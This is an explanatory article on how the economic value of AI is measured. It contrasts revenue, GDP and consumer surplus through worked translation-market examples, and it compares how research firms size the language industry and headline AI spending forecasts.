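# Measuring the economic value of AI: what market sizes, GDP and user valuations show about benefit

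## What is the difference between the revenue AI earns and the benefit it brings?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a program. Companies, governments and researchers publish many figures for its economic value. Some are sales, the money customers pay firms for AI. Others are contributions to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of what a country produces. A smaller number are estimates of how much better off AI makes its users, including the many who pay nothing. People often call all of these "value", but the same service can be large on one measure and close to zero on another.

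Machine translation, the translation of text or speech by software, shows the difference between revenue and benefit unusually well. In the Georgetown experiment of 1954, a computer turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The researchers expected to solve the whole problem within a few years, but it took longer. Google launched its free service, Google Translate, in 2006 and rebuilt it around neural networks (programs that learn from examples) in 2016. More than 500 million people a day now use it, and it covers 249 languages and language varieties. Firms in the language industry also sell translation, interpreting, subtitling and related services or software, whether people or machines do the work. An agency may charge a good deal to translate a page that someone could translate for free on a phone. Economists therefore have a price for human translation to compare against,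 and a huge amount of use that doesn't appear in sales figures.

### Sales, value added and GDP

Suppose a manufacturer pays a translation agency $1,000 to put a manual into German. That $1,000 is the agency's revenue, the money it takes in from sales. Market size is an estimate of what buyers spend on a defined set of products in a period, usually a year, so it depends on which products are included. An analyst sizing the language industry would count the full $1,000. An analyst sizing machine translation software would count only what the agency spent on its software, perhaps $100. Choices like this are one reason published figures for translation disagree. Companies looking for investors often quote the addressable market, which is the spending a seller could in principle compete for. It might include money that nobody has spent yet, such as what it would cost to translate all the manuals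 that manufacturers now leave untranslated.

If the agency pays $600 of its $1,000 to a freelance translator and $100 to a software company, economists call these purchases intermediate inputs, meaning goods and services that a firm uses up in making something else. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, defines value added as output (for most industries, sales) minus intermediate inputs. Value added pays for wages, production taxes and profit. The agency's value added is therefore $300. If the translator and the software company buy no inputs themselves, their value added is $600 and $100, and the total for all three is the $1,000 the manufacturer paid. Adding up their revenues would give $1,700, because it counts the $700 of inputs twice. This is an easy mistake to make in an industry where agencies subcontract so much of the work.

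GDP is the sum of value added across every industry in a country. BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* also describes it from the buyers' side, as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. The German manual is not a final good, so its cost counts toward GDP as part of the price of the machines that the manufacturer sells. A family that pays $80 for a translated birth certificate is the final user, so the $80 counts directly as consumption.

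Economists have long warned against reading any of this as a measure of welfare, or how well off people are. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) quotes a 1934 warning from Simon Kuznets, who built the first official national income estimates for the United States, that one can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income. *Measuring Economic Welfare* (Reinsdorf, 2020), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, explains the problem with an old example. Diamonds cost far more than water, even though water is vital and diamonds are not. This is because prices reflect what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and a household with plenty of water will pay very little for another litre. The household would pay almost anything to avoid losing all its water, but that value doesn't appear in its water bill.

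### What buyers and sellers gain

Economists measure the benefit starting from willingness to pay (WTP), the largest sum a person would pay to get something they lack. In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, Marshall called the gap between that sum and the price "consumer's surplus". His example is a man buying tea. At 20 shillings a pound, the man would buy just one pound a year. He would buy a second at 14 shillings, and one more at each of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. The actual price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds and pays 14 shillings, which is the merchant's revenue. The tea is worth at least 59 shillings to him (20 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2), which leaves a surplus of 45. A tenant who would pay $12 to understand a letter from a foreign landlord, and pays $2, has a consumer surplus of $10. If the tenant uses a free app instead, the surplus is $12 and the tenant adds nothing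 to anyone's sales.

The analysis of free services is older still. In *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works*, the French engineer Dupuit (1844) imagined a footbridge that people cross free of charge 2,080,000 times a year. He raised a toll on it one centime at a time and counted the crossings that would stop at each step. The 330,000 crossings that stop at one centime are worth about one centime each, the next 294,000 about two centimes, and so on up to 15 centimes, when the last crossings stop. All the crossings together are worth 102,000 francs a year. With a toll of 5 centimes, 770,000 crossings remain. The toll collector takes 38,500 francs and the people still crossing keep a benefit of 27,500. The other 36,000 francs of benefit is lost because the other walkers now go round by another bridge. The toll therefore raises revenue from nothing to 38,500 francs while reducing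 the bridge's total benefit from 102,000 francs to 66,000.

Sellers also gain. Their gain, called producer surplus, is what they receive minus the least they would have accepted. A translator who would do a page for $60 and gets $80 has a producer surplus of $20. Producer surplus is less than revenue because it excludes the cost of doing the work. It is usually more than profit because fixed costs, such as a software firm's cost of developing a program, have not been subtracted. OpenStax's *3.5 Demand, Supply, and Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, adds consumer and producer surplus to get social surplus, also called total surplus. Economists often use changes in that total to approximate changes in welfare, in a fairly narrow sense of the word. Reinsdorf, for instance, uses "economic welfare" for consumption and the resources behind it, and puts happiness and trust under the wider heading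 of well-being.

### A market for translated pages

Imagine a town where the demand for translated pages follows a simple rule:

Q = 1,000 − 10P

P is the price of a page in dollars and Q is the number of pages people buy in a year. At $100, nobody buys any. For each dollar the price falls, people buy ten more pages a year, and each additional page is worth a little less to its buyer than the one before.

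At first only human translators work there. A page costs $60 to produce, nearly all of it for the translator's time, and sells for $80. People buy 200 pages, so revenue is $16,000. The buyer who values a page most would have paid almost $100 and so gains almost $20, while a buyer willing to pay only $80 gains nothing. The average gain is $10 a page, which makes the consumer surplus $2,000. On a graph, this is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price (½ × 200 × $20). Producers receive $20 a page above cost, so producer surplus is 200 × $20, or $4,000.

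Then a machine arrives that makes an equally good page for $1, and its owner charges $5. People now buy 950 pages. Revenue drops to $4,750. Consumer surplus is ½ × 950 × $95 = $45,125, and producer surplus is 950 × $4 = $3,800.

| | Human, $80 a page | Machine, $5 a page | Machine, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages bought | 200 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Revenue | $16,000 | $4,750 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $2,000 | $45,125 | $50,000 |
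| Producer surplus | $4,000 | $3,800 | −$1,000 |
| Total surplus | $6,000 | $48,925 | $49,000 |

So revenue falls by 70 percent while total surplus rises about eightfold. Buyers gain $43,125, but only $15,000 of that comes from saving $75 on each of the 200 pages they were already buying. The other $28,125 comes from 750 pages, such as menus, product reviews and messages from relatives, that nobody would have had translated at $80 a page.

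The buyers would have paid at most $49,875 for all 950 pages, so valuing them at the human price, which gives $76,000, is far too high here. The $76,000 is the replacement cost, what it would cost to have the same work done another way. Dupuit found the same error in calculations about canals. Slate that sells for 20 francs a thousand when carried by canal might have cost 1,000 francs by mule, but the canal has not given anyone 980 francs of benefit if a tax of 20 francs would make every buyer go back to using tiles.

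At a price of zero, the provider earns no revenue and consumer surplus reaches $50,000. Each page still costs a dollar to make, so the provider loses $1,000 unless advertising or another business covers the cost. Total surplus would be $5 higher at a price of $1, because the last ten pages are worth less to their readers than the dollar each one costs to make.

Producer surplus is nearly the same with the $5 machine as with human translators, but the translators lose $4,000 and the software firm gains $3,800. Dupuit held that moving money from Peter to Paul doesn't change the total, but that the state should still care about Peter. The translators may also lose more than the table shows, because counting their time as a $60 cost assumes they can earn $60 doing something else. If they can't, they lose up to another $12,000.

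How much of the gain to credit to the machine depends on what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. If competition among human translators had been about to push their price down to $60, people would have bought 400 pages and total surplus would have been $8,000 without the machine. The machine would then account for a gain of $40,925 instead of $42,925. The correction is small here, but it can be large in other cases. Dupuit describes two railways with equal traffic, fares and receipts. One is very useful because it replaced a long, bad road, while the other runs beside a steamboat service and saves its passengers a few minutes.

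### When revenue rises and users lose

Suppose the software firm in the town with the $5 machine buys up its rivals. It now has market power, meaning it can raise its price without losing its customers to a competitor, and it charges $50 a page. The software is as good as before. People buy 500 pages, so revenue rises from $4,750 to $25,000 and producer surplus from $3,800 to $24,500, while consumer surplus falls from $45,125 to $12,500.

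Most of what users lose goes to the firm, which collects another $45 on each of the 500 pages it still sells. But total surplus also falls by $11,925, because 450 pages that people valued at more than $5 each, and that cost $1 each to translate, no longer get translated. Economists call this a deadweight loss, which OpenStax compares to throwing money away. Measured by revenue, the market still grows more than fivefold.

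The same revenue can come with very different benefits. In this town, a price of $20 brings in $16,000, as does a price of $80, but consumer surplus is $32,000 at the lower price and $2,000 at the higher one. Dupuit noticed the same thing about taxes. A government can usually raise a given sum with either a low rate or a high one, but the high rate does far more harm.

### Prices and gains in actual AI markets

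The fall from $80 to $5 is small compared with the fall in the price of the cheapest AI models. Firms charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and by early 2026 an economy model such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and was as good or better. That is a 600-fold fall, and if the newer model is better, the quality-adjusted price, which corrects for improvements in the product, fell even further. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the price of "intelligence" fell roughly a thousandfold. The prices of flagship models have not followed the same path as those of economy models.

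Whether revenue shrinks or grows when prices fall depends on how strongly buyers respond. An earlier version of that paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, which means that a small price cut raises use by slightly more than the same percentage and revenue barely moves. Demand in the imaginary town behaves this way around $50. Cutting the price from $55 to $45 leaves revenue at $24,750 but raises consumer surplus from $10,125 to $15,125. The estimate is preliminary, and businesses that need years to reorganise around cheap AI could respond more strongly in the long run. For now, though, it gives some reason to expect roughly flat revenue even while users benefit more.

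Brynjolfsson uses the term "transition goods" for products that replace something people used to pay for, as Wikipedia replaced the Encyclopaedia Britannica and digital photography replaced film. By his figures, people took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from 50 cents to zero. In such cases, he argues, GDP falls and consumer surplus rises. Reinsdorf agrees that consumers gain but sees no paradox, because nominal GDP, which adds up production at current prices, was never meant to measure welfare. People spend what they save on other things, and if statisticians record the fall in price properly, GDP corrected for price changes should rise. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on price changes that are hard to measure accurately.

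Sellers have historically kept little of the value that new technology creates. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in postwar American business captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, brought American users about $97 billion of benefit in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of revenue. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual benefit at $183 billion by July 2026. Both benefit estimates come from surveys of willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. Researchers can ask about this even when the product is free.

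### What surplus analysis assumes

The demand curve was given for the imaginary town, but it isn't for real markets, and Marshall warned that nobody can guess with any accuracy what people would buy at prices very different from the usual ones. He did not think this mattered much in practice, because most questions concern small changes around the usual price. It does matter for free translation, where the usual price is zero and the question is what people would lose if they had to go without. Nearly all of the surplus therefore lies at prices that users have never faced. Marshall also pointed out that the benefits of two products serving the same purpose cannot be added together. Users would lose very little if one free translation app closed, because they could switch to another, but they would lose a great deal if every app closed.

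Surplus analysis also assumes that people know what they are buying. Where buyers can see a difference in quality, their demand already reflects it. Dupuit's merchants might save 0.87 francs by sending goods by canal and still be only a few centimes better off, because canals were slow and unreliable. But someone who needs a machine to read German will struggle to judge how well it does so. Suppose each of the 950 machine pages at $5 is worth $30 less than its buyer believes, because of errors the buyer cannot see. Sales and the observed demand curve would be unchanged, so an economist would still calculate a consumer surplus of $45,125, when the true figure is $16,625. If the buyers had known about the errors, they would have bought only 650 pages and gained $21,125.

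These calculations also assume that a purchase affects only the buyer and the seller. A clinic that translates its leaflets with a free app saves money, but its demand for translation doesn't reflect the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose because of a translation error. The calculations can also miss benefits, such as the help a shopkeeper's translated sign gives to foreign visitors. Estimating how large these effects are for AI requires evidence beyond the demand curve.

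Economists have argued longest over the assumption that a dollar of surplus counts the same whoever receives it. A law firm might pay $95 for a page of a contract, while an asylum seeker might be able to pay only $2 for the page on which a hearing depends. The contract page is then worth 47 times as much in the surplus calculation. According to Anderson and Engers in *Consumer Surplus*, critics object that the method gives too much weight to the preferences of the rich, who can pay more, and defenders reply that it measures efficiency and that redistribution is a separate matter. Marshall partly agreed with the critics. He thought the problem was small for goods that all classes buy, like tea and salt, but serious for champagne and pineapples.

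One remedy is to give an extra dollar less weight the more a person already consumes. Reinsdorf cites an index by economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow that does this, so that the same percentage gain counts equally for everyone. A gain of $10 to a migrant living on $5,000 a year then counts as much as $100 to a lawyer living on $50,000. A free translation app used mostly by poor people could therefore rank above a paid service that produces several times as much surplus in dollars.

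## How is the translation market measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Most of the figures quoted for the size of the language industry come from three research firms that specialize in it. Nimdzi (2026) puts it at $72.6 billion in 2025. Slator's podcast episode *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* gives $30.85 billion for the same year. The parts listed in CSA Research's *Global Market Survey* add up to about $52 billion. Much of the gap arises because the firms count different things. But each also has to estimate the sales of many thousands of small companies that publish no accounts, and changing the definitions would not show how accurate those estimates are.

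### Surveying a sample of suppliers

CSA Research starts from a list of about 27,000 companies, which it treats as the whole supply side of the market. To be listed, a company needs at least two full-time employees, a minimum revenue that varies by country, and visible activity in the market (DePalma and Lommel, 2026, *Methodology*). This excludes most freelancers, but the prices agencies charge still include what they pay freelancers.

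The firm then invites companies to fill in an online survey, in English or Chinese, and gives free reports to those that finish it. Staff compare each company's revenue with its number of employees and its answers from earlier years, and contact the company when something looks wrong, such as revenue that seems off by a factor of ten. They sort all the companies into clusters with similar profiles and use the ones that answered to estimate figures for those that didn't. Finally, they subtract sales between providers and adjust the result for economic conditions. In 2019, according to CSA Research's *Sizing the Language Market*, the sample was 589 companies out of slightly more than 18,000, or about 3 percent.

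A voluntary survey can misjudge the size of the market if the companies that answer differ from those that don't. Suppose one cluster holds 5,000 small European agencies, and 100 of them answer, with average sales of $800,000. Scaling up gives $4 billion. If the other agencies average only $640,000, the true figure is about $3.2 billion and the estimate is nearly a quarter too high. DePalma and Lommel note that a provider may keep quiet about a bad year. CSA Research aims for a confidence level of 95 percent or more, but a confidence level accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for differences between companies that choose to answer and those that don't.

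Small companies affect the total so much because they make up most of the market. In CSA Research's breakdown, the ten largest providers have $4.21 billion of revenue, the next 90 have $3.21 billion, and the remaining 26,900 or so have $44.52 billion, or about $1.65 million each. If the true average for that last group were a tenth lower, the total would drop by about $4.5 billion, more than the combined revenue of the ten largest providers.

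CSA Research also doesn't date the $52 billion total, which is probably not for 2025. In the ranking that CSA Research (2026) compiled from its latest survey, the ten largest providers have $4.54 billion of revenue from language work, not $4.21 billion. Lommel and DePalma (2024), in *Q4 2024 Market Forecasts Remain Steady*, put the market at $49.68 billion in 2023 and expected about the same for 2024. The closest match is the forecast of almost $52 billion for 2020 in Statista's *Market size of the global language services industry*, a series based on CSA Research data that gives $49.6 billion for 2019. This match is a reason not to compare the $52 billion with figures for 2025, though it doesn't prove that the total dates from 2020. The $49.68 billion for 2023 is safer to use.

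### Ranking the large firms and estimating the rest

Nimdzi works from the top down. Its analysts look for providers with revenue of $1 million or more, with help from local experts and more than a dozen trade associations. They collect revenue figures from annual reports, press releases and stock exchange listings, talk to managers where they can, and publish a ranking of the 100 largest providers.

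Nimdzi marks 29 of the 100 revenues as its own estimates, including four of the top ten. Of those 29, 19 are identical to the previous year's figures in *The 2025 Nimdzi 100* (Varga and Groot Nibbelink, 2025). DeepL, a German company that sells AI translation, is listed at $197.0 million in both editions. Repeating last year's figure is reasonable when a company discloses nothing, but it records zero growth for a company that may have grown or shrunk a lot.

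Nimdzi usually counts a company's whole revenue, because outsiders can rarely tell how much of it comes from language work. It therefore lists TransPerfect, the largest provider in its ranking, at $1.32 billion. CSA Research gives the same total but attributes only $660 million of it to language and related content services. Nimdzi does separate the language work for GienTech, a Chinese technology company, and lists $364.5 million of its total revenue of about $1.5 billion. The two firms' rankings also cover different companies. CSA Research ranks private companies only if they take part in its survey, and it names 61 others that would probably have qualified, including five of Nimdzi's top ten.

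All this affects the ranking more than the total. The difference over TransPerfect is less than 1 percent of the $72.6 billion total. The 100 ranked companies have combined revenue of $14.3 billion, so around $58 billion, or 80 percent of the industry, is Nimdzi's estimate for everyone else. The methods appendix has six points on how the analysts compile the ranking but no formula for that estimate.

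Nimdzi reports that the industry grew by 1.2 percent in 2025, but a rough calculation from its own growth rates for large and small providers suggests that it shrank. The top 100 providers grew by 1.1 or 1.3 percent (Nimdzi gives both figures), while the rest, which have about four-fifths of the revenue, shrank by 1.1 percent. Together, these rates imply a fall of 0.6 or 0.7 percent, from $71.7 billion in 2024 to about $71.2 billion. Companies that entered the ranking for the first time may account for some of the $1.4 billion difference between this estimate and Nimdzi's total. The difference is small next to the total but larger than the $0.9 billion of growth that Nimdzi reports for the year.

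Nimdzi also tells companies that sell language services to treat only 60 percent of its total as their addressable market, for two reasons. First, the total includes work that buyers do in-house. The European Union, for example, employs about 5,000 staff translators and interpreters. Second, the total counts some money twice, as with the $1,000 manual, because it includes both the agencies' revenue and the revenue of the suppliers they pay.

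Sixty percent of $72.6 billion is $43.6 billion, which goes to outside sellers. Nimdzi doesn't say how much of the other $29 billion is double counting and how much is in-house work. The world's total spending on language work, including the pay of in-house staff, could therefore be anywhere from about $44 billion, if nearly all of the $29 billion is double counting, to about $73 billion, if nearly all of it is in-house work. The $43.6 billion is the same either way if the 60 percent is right, but such a round figure is presumably a rule of thumb.

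### Adding up what buyers spend

Slator instead estimates what customers pay. Its *2025 Language Industry Market Report* (2025) lists what to count, including translation, dubbing, subtitling, captions and multilingual content generation. It then divides the buyers into 15 groups, such as healthcare, gaming and government, and looks at what drives each group's spending. Measuring customers' spending avoids double counting. The manufacturer's $1,000 manual counts as $1,000 however many subcontractors work on it, because the manufacturer pays only once. Slator calls its total an addressable market, but in practice it is an estimate of what buyers actually spend.

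Outsiders can't check the calculation. Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry* (2024) explains a total of $27.03 billion for 2023 only as the product of proprietary methods and third-party analysis. That total covered translation, localization (adapting a product to a local market), interpreting, subtitling and dubbing. The 2025 report included more services and gave a total of $31.70 billion. This is 17 percent higher, but much of the increase could come from the added services.

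The year given for a figure can also be misleading. When Slator published the report, it gave the $31.70 billion as its figure for 2025. A year later it put 2025 at $30.85 billion and called this a fall of 2.7 percent, which implies $31.7 billion in 2024. The earlier figure must therefore describe 2024.

Within the total, Slator has traditional service firms down 5.1 percent and technology platforms up nearly 20 percent. If the two groups make up the whole market, platforms must have had a little under a tenth of it in 2024 for the total to fall by 2.7 percent. Their rapid growth would then have added only about $0.6 billion (from about $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion), while service firms lost about $1.5 billion (from $28.7 billion to $27.2 billion).

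Lower prices could explain the fall, as in the imaginary town. Nimdzi reports that clients sometimes expect AI to cut their bills by as much as 75 percent. Revenue could also fall because customers are short of money and translate less, and Nimdzi reports that many providers received fewer orders in 2025 than in 2024. Separating the two effects would require a count of the words or pages translated, which spending totals don't include.

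### How far the totals can be reconciled

| | Total | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimdzi | $72.6 billion | 2025 | Providers' revenue, including sales to one another, plus in-house work |
| Nimdzi, at 60 percent | $43.6 billion | 2025 | The part open to outside sellers |
| Lommel and DePalma | $49.7 billion | 2023 | Providers' revenue without sales to one another |
| Slator | $30.85 billion | 2025 | Buyers' spending on a defined list of services and technology |

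Without double counting and in-house work, Nimdzi's figure is within about $6 billion of CSA Research's, and the two are for different years. They agree fairly well, given how much each firm has to estimate. Slator's total is still about $13 billion lower than Nimdzi's reduced figure.

Part of that gap comes from data work. Language companies increasingly sell services such as collecting recordings, labelling text and checking AI output. Nimdzi counts these services as part of the language industry and ranks data companies such as Appen. Slator treats them as a separate market, which its *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* (2026) puts at about $9.3 billion in 2026, growing 18 percent a year. If the market grew at that rate from 2025 to 2026, it was worth almost $8 billion in 2025. Even if Nimdzi's reduced total included all of this, about $5 billion of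 the gap would remain. It almost certainly includes much less, because general data companies outside the language industry compete for the same work.

Nimdzi counts whole companies, which adds a little more to the gap. For example, it counts Keywords Studios, which sells a range of services to video game makers, at $850 million. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different guesses about small companies, and published information isn't enough to tell whose guess is better.

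Using an official industry code, IBISWorld (2026) expects the revenue of American translation and interpreting firms to grow by 2.4 percent a year, reaching $11.1 billion in 2031. That implies a little under $10 billion in 2026. Nimdzi estimates that buyers in North America spent $30.6 billion in 2025, or $18.4 billion at 60 percent. The $30.6 billion figure is about three times IBISWorld's, partly because Nimdzi includes Canada and purchases from foreign providers, and partly because the official code leaves out businesses such as dubbing studios and software companies.

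The firms also disagree about whether the industry is growing or shrinking. Nimdzi's figure for 2025 is 1.2 percent growth, while Slator's is a 2.7 percent decline.

### What happened to the forecasts

In the spring of 2025, Varga and Groot Nibbelink forecast for Nimdzi that the language industry would grow from $71.7 billion in 2024 to $75.7 billion in 2025 and $92.3 billion in 2029. A year later, Nimdzi estimated the 2025 figure at $72.6 billion and lowered its 2029 forecast to $75.5 billion. By that estimate, the industry grew by $0.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $4.0 billion Nimdzi had forecast.

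Nimdzi's forecast for 2029 dropped by $16.8 billion, or 18 percent. About $3.8 billion of the drop comes from the lower starting point. The other $13 billion comes from cutting the assumed growth rate from about 5 percent a year to about 1 percent, a difference that compounds over four years.

Nimdzi had already cut its forecast once. In 2024 it assumed growth of 7 percent a year, which would have taken the industry from $67.9 billion in 2023 to about $102 billion in 2029. In two years, its forecast for 2029 fell from about $102 billion to $92.3 billion and then to $75.5 billion. The last figure may prove too low, and nobody can check it before 2029. But the revisions show how much a five-year forecast depends on the growth rate that analysts consider normal when they write it.

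Nimdzi is fairly open about this. In the 2026 edition, it describes its forecast as highly uncertain and adds an optimistic version. The optimistic figure for 2030 is $96.9 billion in the summary but $86.2 billion in the market chapter. Nimdzi also makes its money by advising language companies, and in the introduction to both editions it tells them that the industry is growing and "there is no end in sight".

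Lommel and DePalma handled the uncertainty better by giving a range. In September 2024, with the year nearly three-quarters over, CSA Research expected growth for the year of between −4.4 and +5.5 percent. On a market of $49.68 billion, that range spans almost $5 billion.

Public accounts of a forecast often leave out this kind of doubt. MultiLingual's *Charting the Nimdzi 100* (2025), an article in a trade magazine, repeated the $92.3 billion figure and described the slower growth as a sign of maturity. MultiLingual's *2026 Nimdzi 100 Report Published and Free to Access* (2026) reported the new total of $72.6 billion without mentioning that the old forecast had failed. Neither article independently supports the numbers, because they come from Nimdzi and MultiLingual's parent company published the 2025 edition.

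### Machine translation on its own

Estimates for machine translation alone are much smaller and vary even more, with the highest figure for 2025 more than nine times the lowest. Among firms that sell reports on many industries, IMARC Group puts the 2025 market at $239 million, another publisher at $603 million, Mordor Intelligence at $1.12 billion and The Business Research Company at $2.28 billion. *Global Machine Translation Market 2026-2030* forecasts growth of $1.93 billion between 2025 and 2030, at 18 percent a year, which implies a market of about $1.5 billion in 2025.

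Different definitions could produce a gap of that size. The agency that sold the $1,000 manual spent $100 on software. If the software did most of the translating and people only corrected it, analysts could reasonably count either the $100 or the whole $1,000 as machine translation.

The variety of sellers makes the market harder to measure. Slator's *How Big is the Machine Translation Market in 2024* (2024) describes several kinds. Microsoft and IBM sell access to translation models, while Amazon and Google offer translation as one of many services on their cloud platforms. DeepL and Systran specialise in it, and agencies such as Lilt and Welocalize sell it together with human work. An analyst can look up or estimate a specialist's revenue, but has to guess how much of a cloud company's very large revenue comes from translation.

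Estimates for individual companies still give some idea of which market figures are plausible. Nimdzi's estimate for DeepL is $197 million. If that is roughly right, IMARC's world market of $239 million leaves $42 million for everyone else. DeepL also sells writing tools, and its $197 million is one of the estimates that Nimdzi carried over unchanged. But even if only half of it came from translation, about $140 million would have to cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Baidu and all the smaller specialists. IMARC's figure is too low for any ordinary meaning of "machine translation." It is also hard to reconcile with IMARC Group's *Language Services Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast* (2026), which puts language services at $78.8 billion in 2025, because machine translation would then be 0.3 percent of the total.

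Slator estimated the machine translation market at $1.55 billion in 2023, up 31 percent in a year. By 2025 it would still have been $1.55 billion with no further growth, or about $2.2 billion with growth of 18 percent a year. A figure between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion is therefore more believable than one of a few hundred million, though outsiders can't inspect the method behind Slator's estimate.

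The highest figure is only about 5 percent of the $43.6 billion that outside sellers of language services can compete for. Machines surely do more than 5 percent of the world's translating, but much of that work brings in little revenue because it is free or nearly free.

### How cheap market reports are made

A search for the size of the translation market returns more of these general reports than work by Nimdzi, CSA Research or Slator. *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019), by the video surveillance publication IPVM, gives one account of how companies produce them, based on an anonymous insider who had worked at one of the major firms. According to IPVM, people with no expertise in an industry repackage what they find through Google and then move on to the next market, while the firms add baseless, optimistic projections and sell each report for thousands of dollars.

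This is one person's account of one employer in 2019, and IPVM has a motive of its own because it sells subscriptions to its research. It doesn't show that IMARC, Mordor, Technavio or The Business Research Company works this way, but writers in other industries have found similar problems. Fabbaloo's *Flawed FDM Market Report Misidentifies Key 3D Printing Players, Undermining Credibility* reports that eight of the 18 manufacturers listed in a report on one type of 3D printer didn't make that type or had long since gone out of business. Commsrisk, a site about risk in telecommunications, criticises a MarketsandMarkets report for its many forecast tables, which a spreadsheet can generate in moments but only an expert in each industry could justify. A commentary in How2Power, a newsletter on power electronics, warns that companies end up quoting counterfeit figures to their investors.

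These cases involve different publishers and products, so the problem isn't confined to one bad employer. But somebody picked these cases because the reports were bad, so they can't show what share of all market reports is unreliable. It makes sense to test each report on its own contents.

Some translation reports do poorly on such tests. Technavio's *Language Translation Software Market Size 2026-2030* (2026) values rule-based machine translation at $4.97 billion in 2024. Rule-based systems, which use handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules, are the old technology that neural networks displaced. Technavio's figure is more than double the highest estimate above for all machine translation in 2025. Technavio may define the term unusually, so a buyer would need to see the definition before relying on the number.

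The sales page for LP Information's *Global Translation and Interpretation Services Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2024-2030* says the market will grow from "US$ million in 2024 to US$ million in 2030", with both numbers left blank. The publisher may be hiding the figures from people who haven't paid. But the sentence is a template that would suit any product, and its wording predicts growth whatever the figures are.

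How2Power advises buyers to look for a publisher that explains its method, cites primary research and has a public track record. By that standard, Nimdzi and CSA Research do much better than the general publishers. CSA Research describes its survey in detail. Nimdzi names the companies it ranks and marks which revenues it has guessed, which is enough detail for readers to find the faults in its figures. Most of the cheaper reports give readers a total and a growth rate, with nothing to check them against.

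### What falls outside the market

Even a perfect count of sales would miss a large part of translation, most obviously free use. It would also miss translation inside software that people buy for some other reason, which Slator calls "Translation as a Feature". Varga and Groot Nibbelink list Adobe, Salesforce, Shopify, Canva and Microsoft Office among the products that now offer something like it.

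Lommel and DePalma acknowledge that CSA Research's model leaves out the language revenue of companies that don't consider themselves language companies. It also can't capture what employees spend on language services without telling their IT department.

Because of these gaps, the measured market can shrink while people translate as much as before or more. Suppose a retailer pays an agency $50,000 a year to translate its product descriptions, then switches to a translation feature that comes free with its shop software. The measured market shrinks by $50,000 a year, though the retailer still gets its translations. They may cover more languages than it could afford before, and they may contain more mistakes, but the market figure doesn't reflect either change.

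Outsourcing in-house work can raise a market total without any increase in translation. If the European Union dismissed its 5,000 translators and interpreters and hired agencies to do the same work, CSA Research's total would rise. Nimdzi's might not change much, because it already includes in-house teams.

Organisations can also translate with models that they download and run on their own computers, such as Google's TranslateGemma and Cohere's Tiny Aya. A hospital that did this would pay for electricity, hardware and staff time, but it might buy nothing that an analyst could recognise as translation.

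General chatbots are the hardest case, because the customer pays one price for many uses. A subscriber might pay $20 a month for a chatbot and use it to translate about a tenth of the time. Dividing the price by use gives $2 for translation. If a separate translation app would cost $10, someone could argue for $10 instead. And if the subscriber would keep paying $20 for a chatbot that couldn't translate, translation brings in no extra revenue. The chatbot company's accounts show only the $20, so they can't be used to choose between these figures. An estimate of translation spending would probably leave out the subscription entirely, although an estimate of all AI spending would count the full $20. The problem is growing as general AI companies compete more with translation specialists. Slator notes that OpenAI launched real-time speech translation shortly after DeepL announced that it would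 do more with voice.

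## What do the headline totals for AI as a whole count?

In November 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world will spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey put the "economic potential" of generative AI at up to $4.4 trillion a year. Gartner adds up payments, more than half of them for computing equipment and capacity, while McKinsey estimated what businesses might gain if they used AI in certain ways. So although the two figures are close, they can't be read as the cost of AI and the return on it. The companies that make the best-known models earn far less than either figure. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

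### What Gartner counts as AI spending

A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), has the full breakdown of the November forecast:

| Worldwide AI spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion |
| Services | $576 billion | $746 billion |
| Software | $458 billion | $649 billion |
| Cybersecurity | $51 billion | $86 billion |
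| Agents and assistants | $30 billion | $67 billion |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | $26 billion | $35 billion |
| Application development platforms | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Data | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $2,746 billion | $4,050 billion |

Generative AI models, which many people now mean by "AI", make up about 1 percent of the total. Infrastructure makes up well over half. In Gartner's May forecast (2026), it covers chips, servers, networking equipment, rented computing power and devices. Services are mostly the work of firms that help other organisations plan, install and run AI.

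"Devices" is a large category. A similar table that Gartner (2025) published in September 2025 listed phones and personal computers separately. Spending on phones able to run generative AI came to $298 billion for 2025, the largest line in the table and 21 times the spending on models. PCs added another $90 billion. These sums are hard to explain unless Gartner counts the whole price of each device. If it does, someone who replaces a broken phone with one of these adds several hundred dollars to world AI spending, even if they never use an AI feature.

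Software has the same problem, because vendors are adding AI to products people already buy. Analysts of the translation market tend to miss translation that comes inside other software. An analyst of AI spending could make the opposite mistake and count most of the price of an office program as AI spending because the program now includes an assistant.

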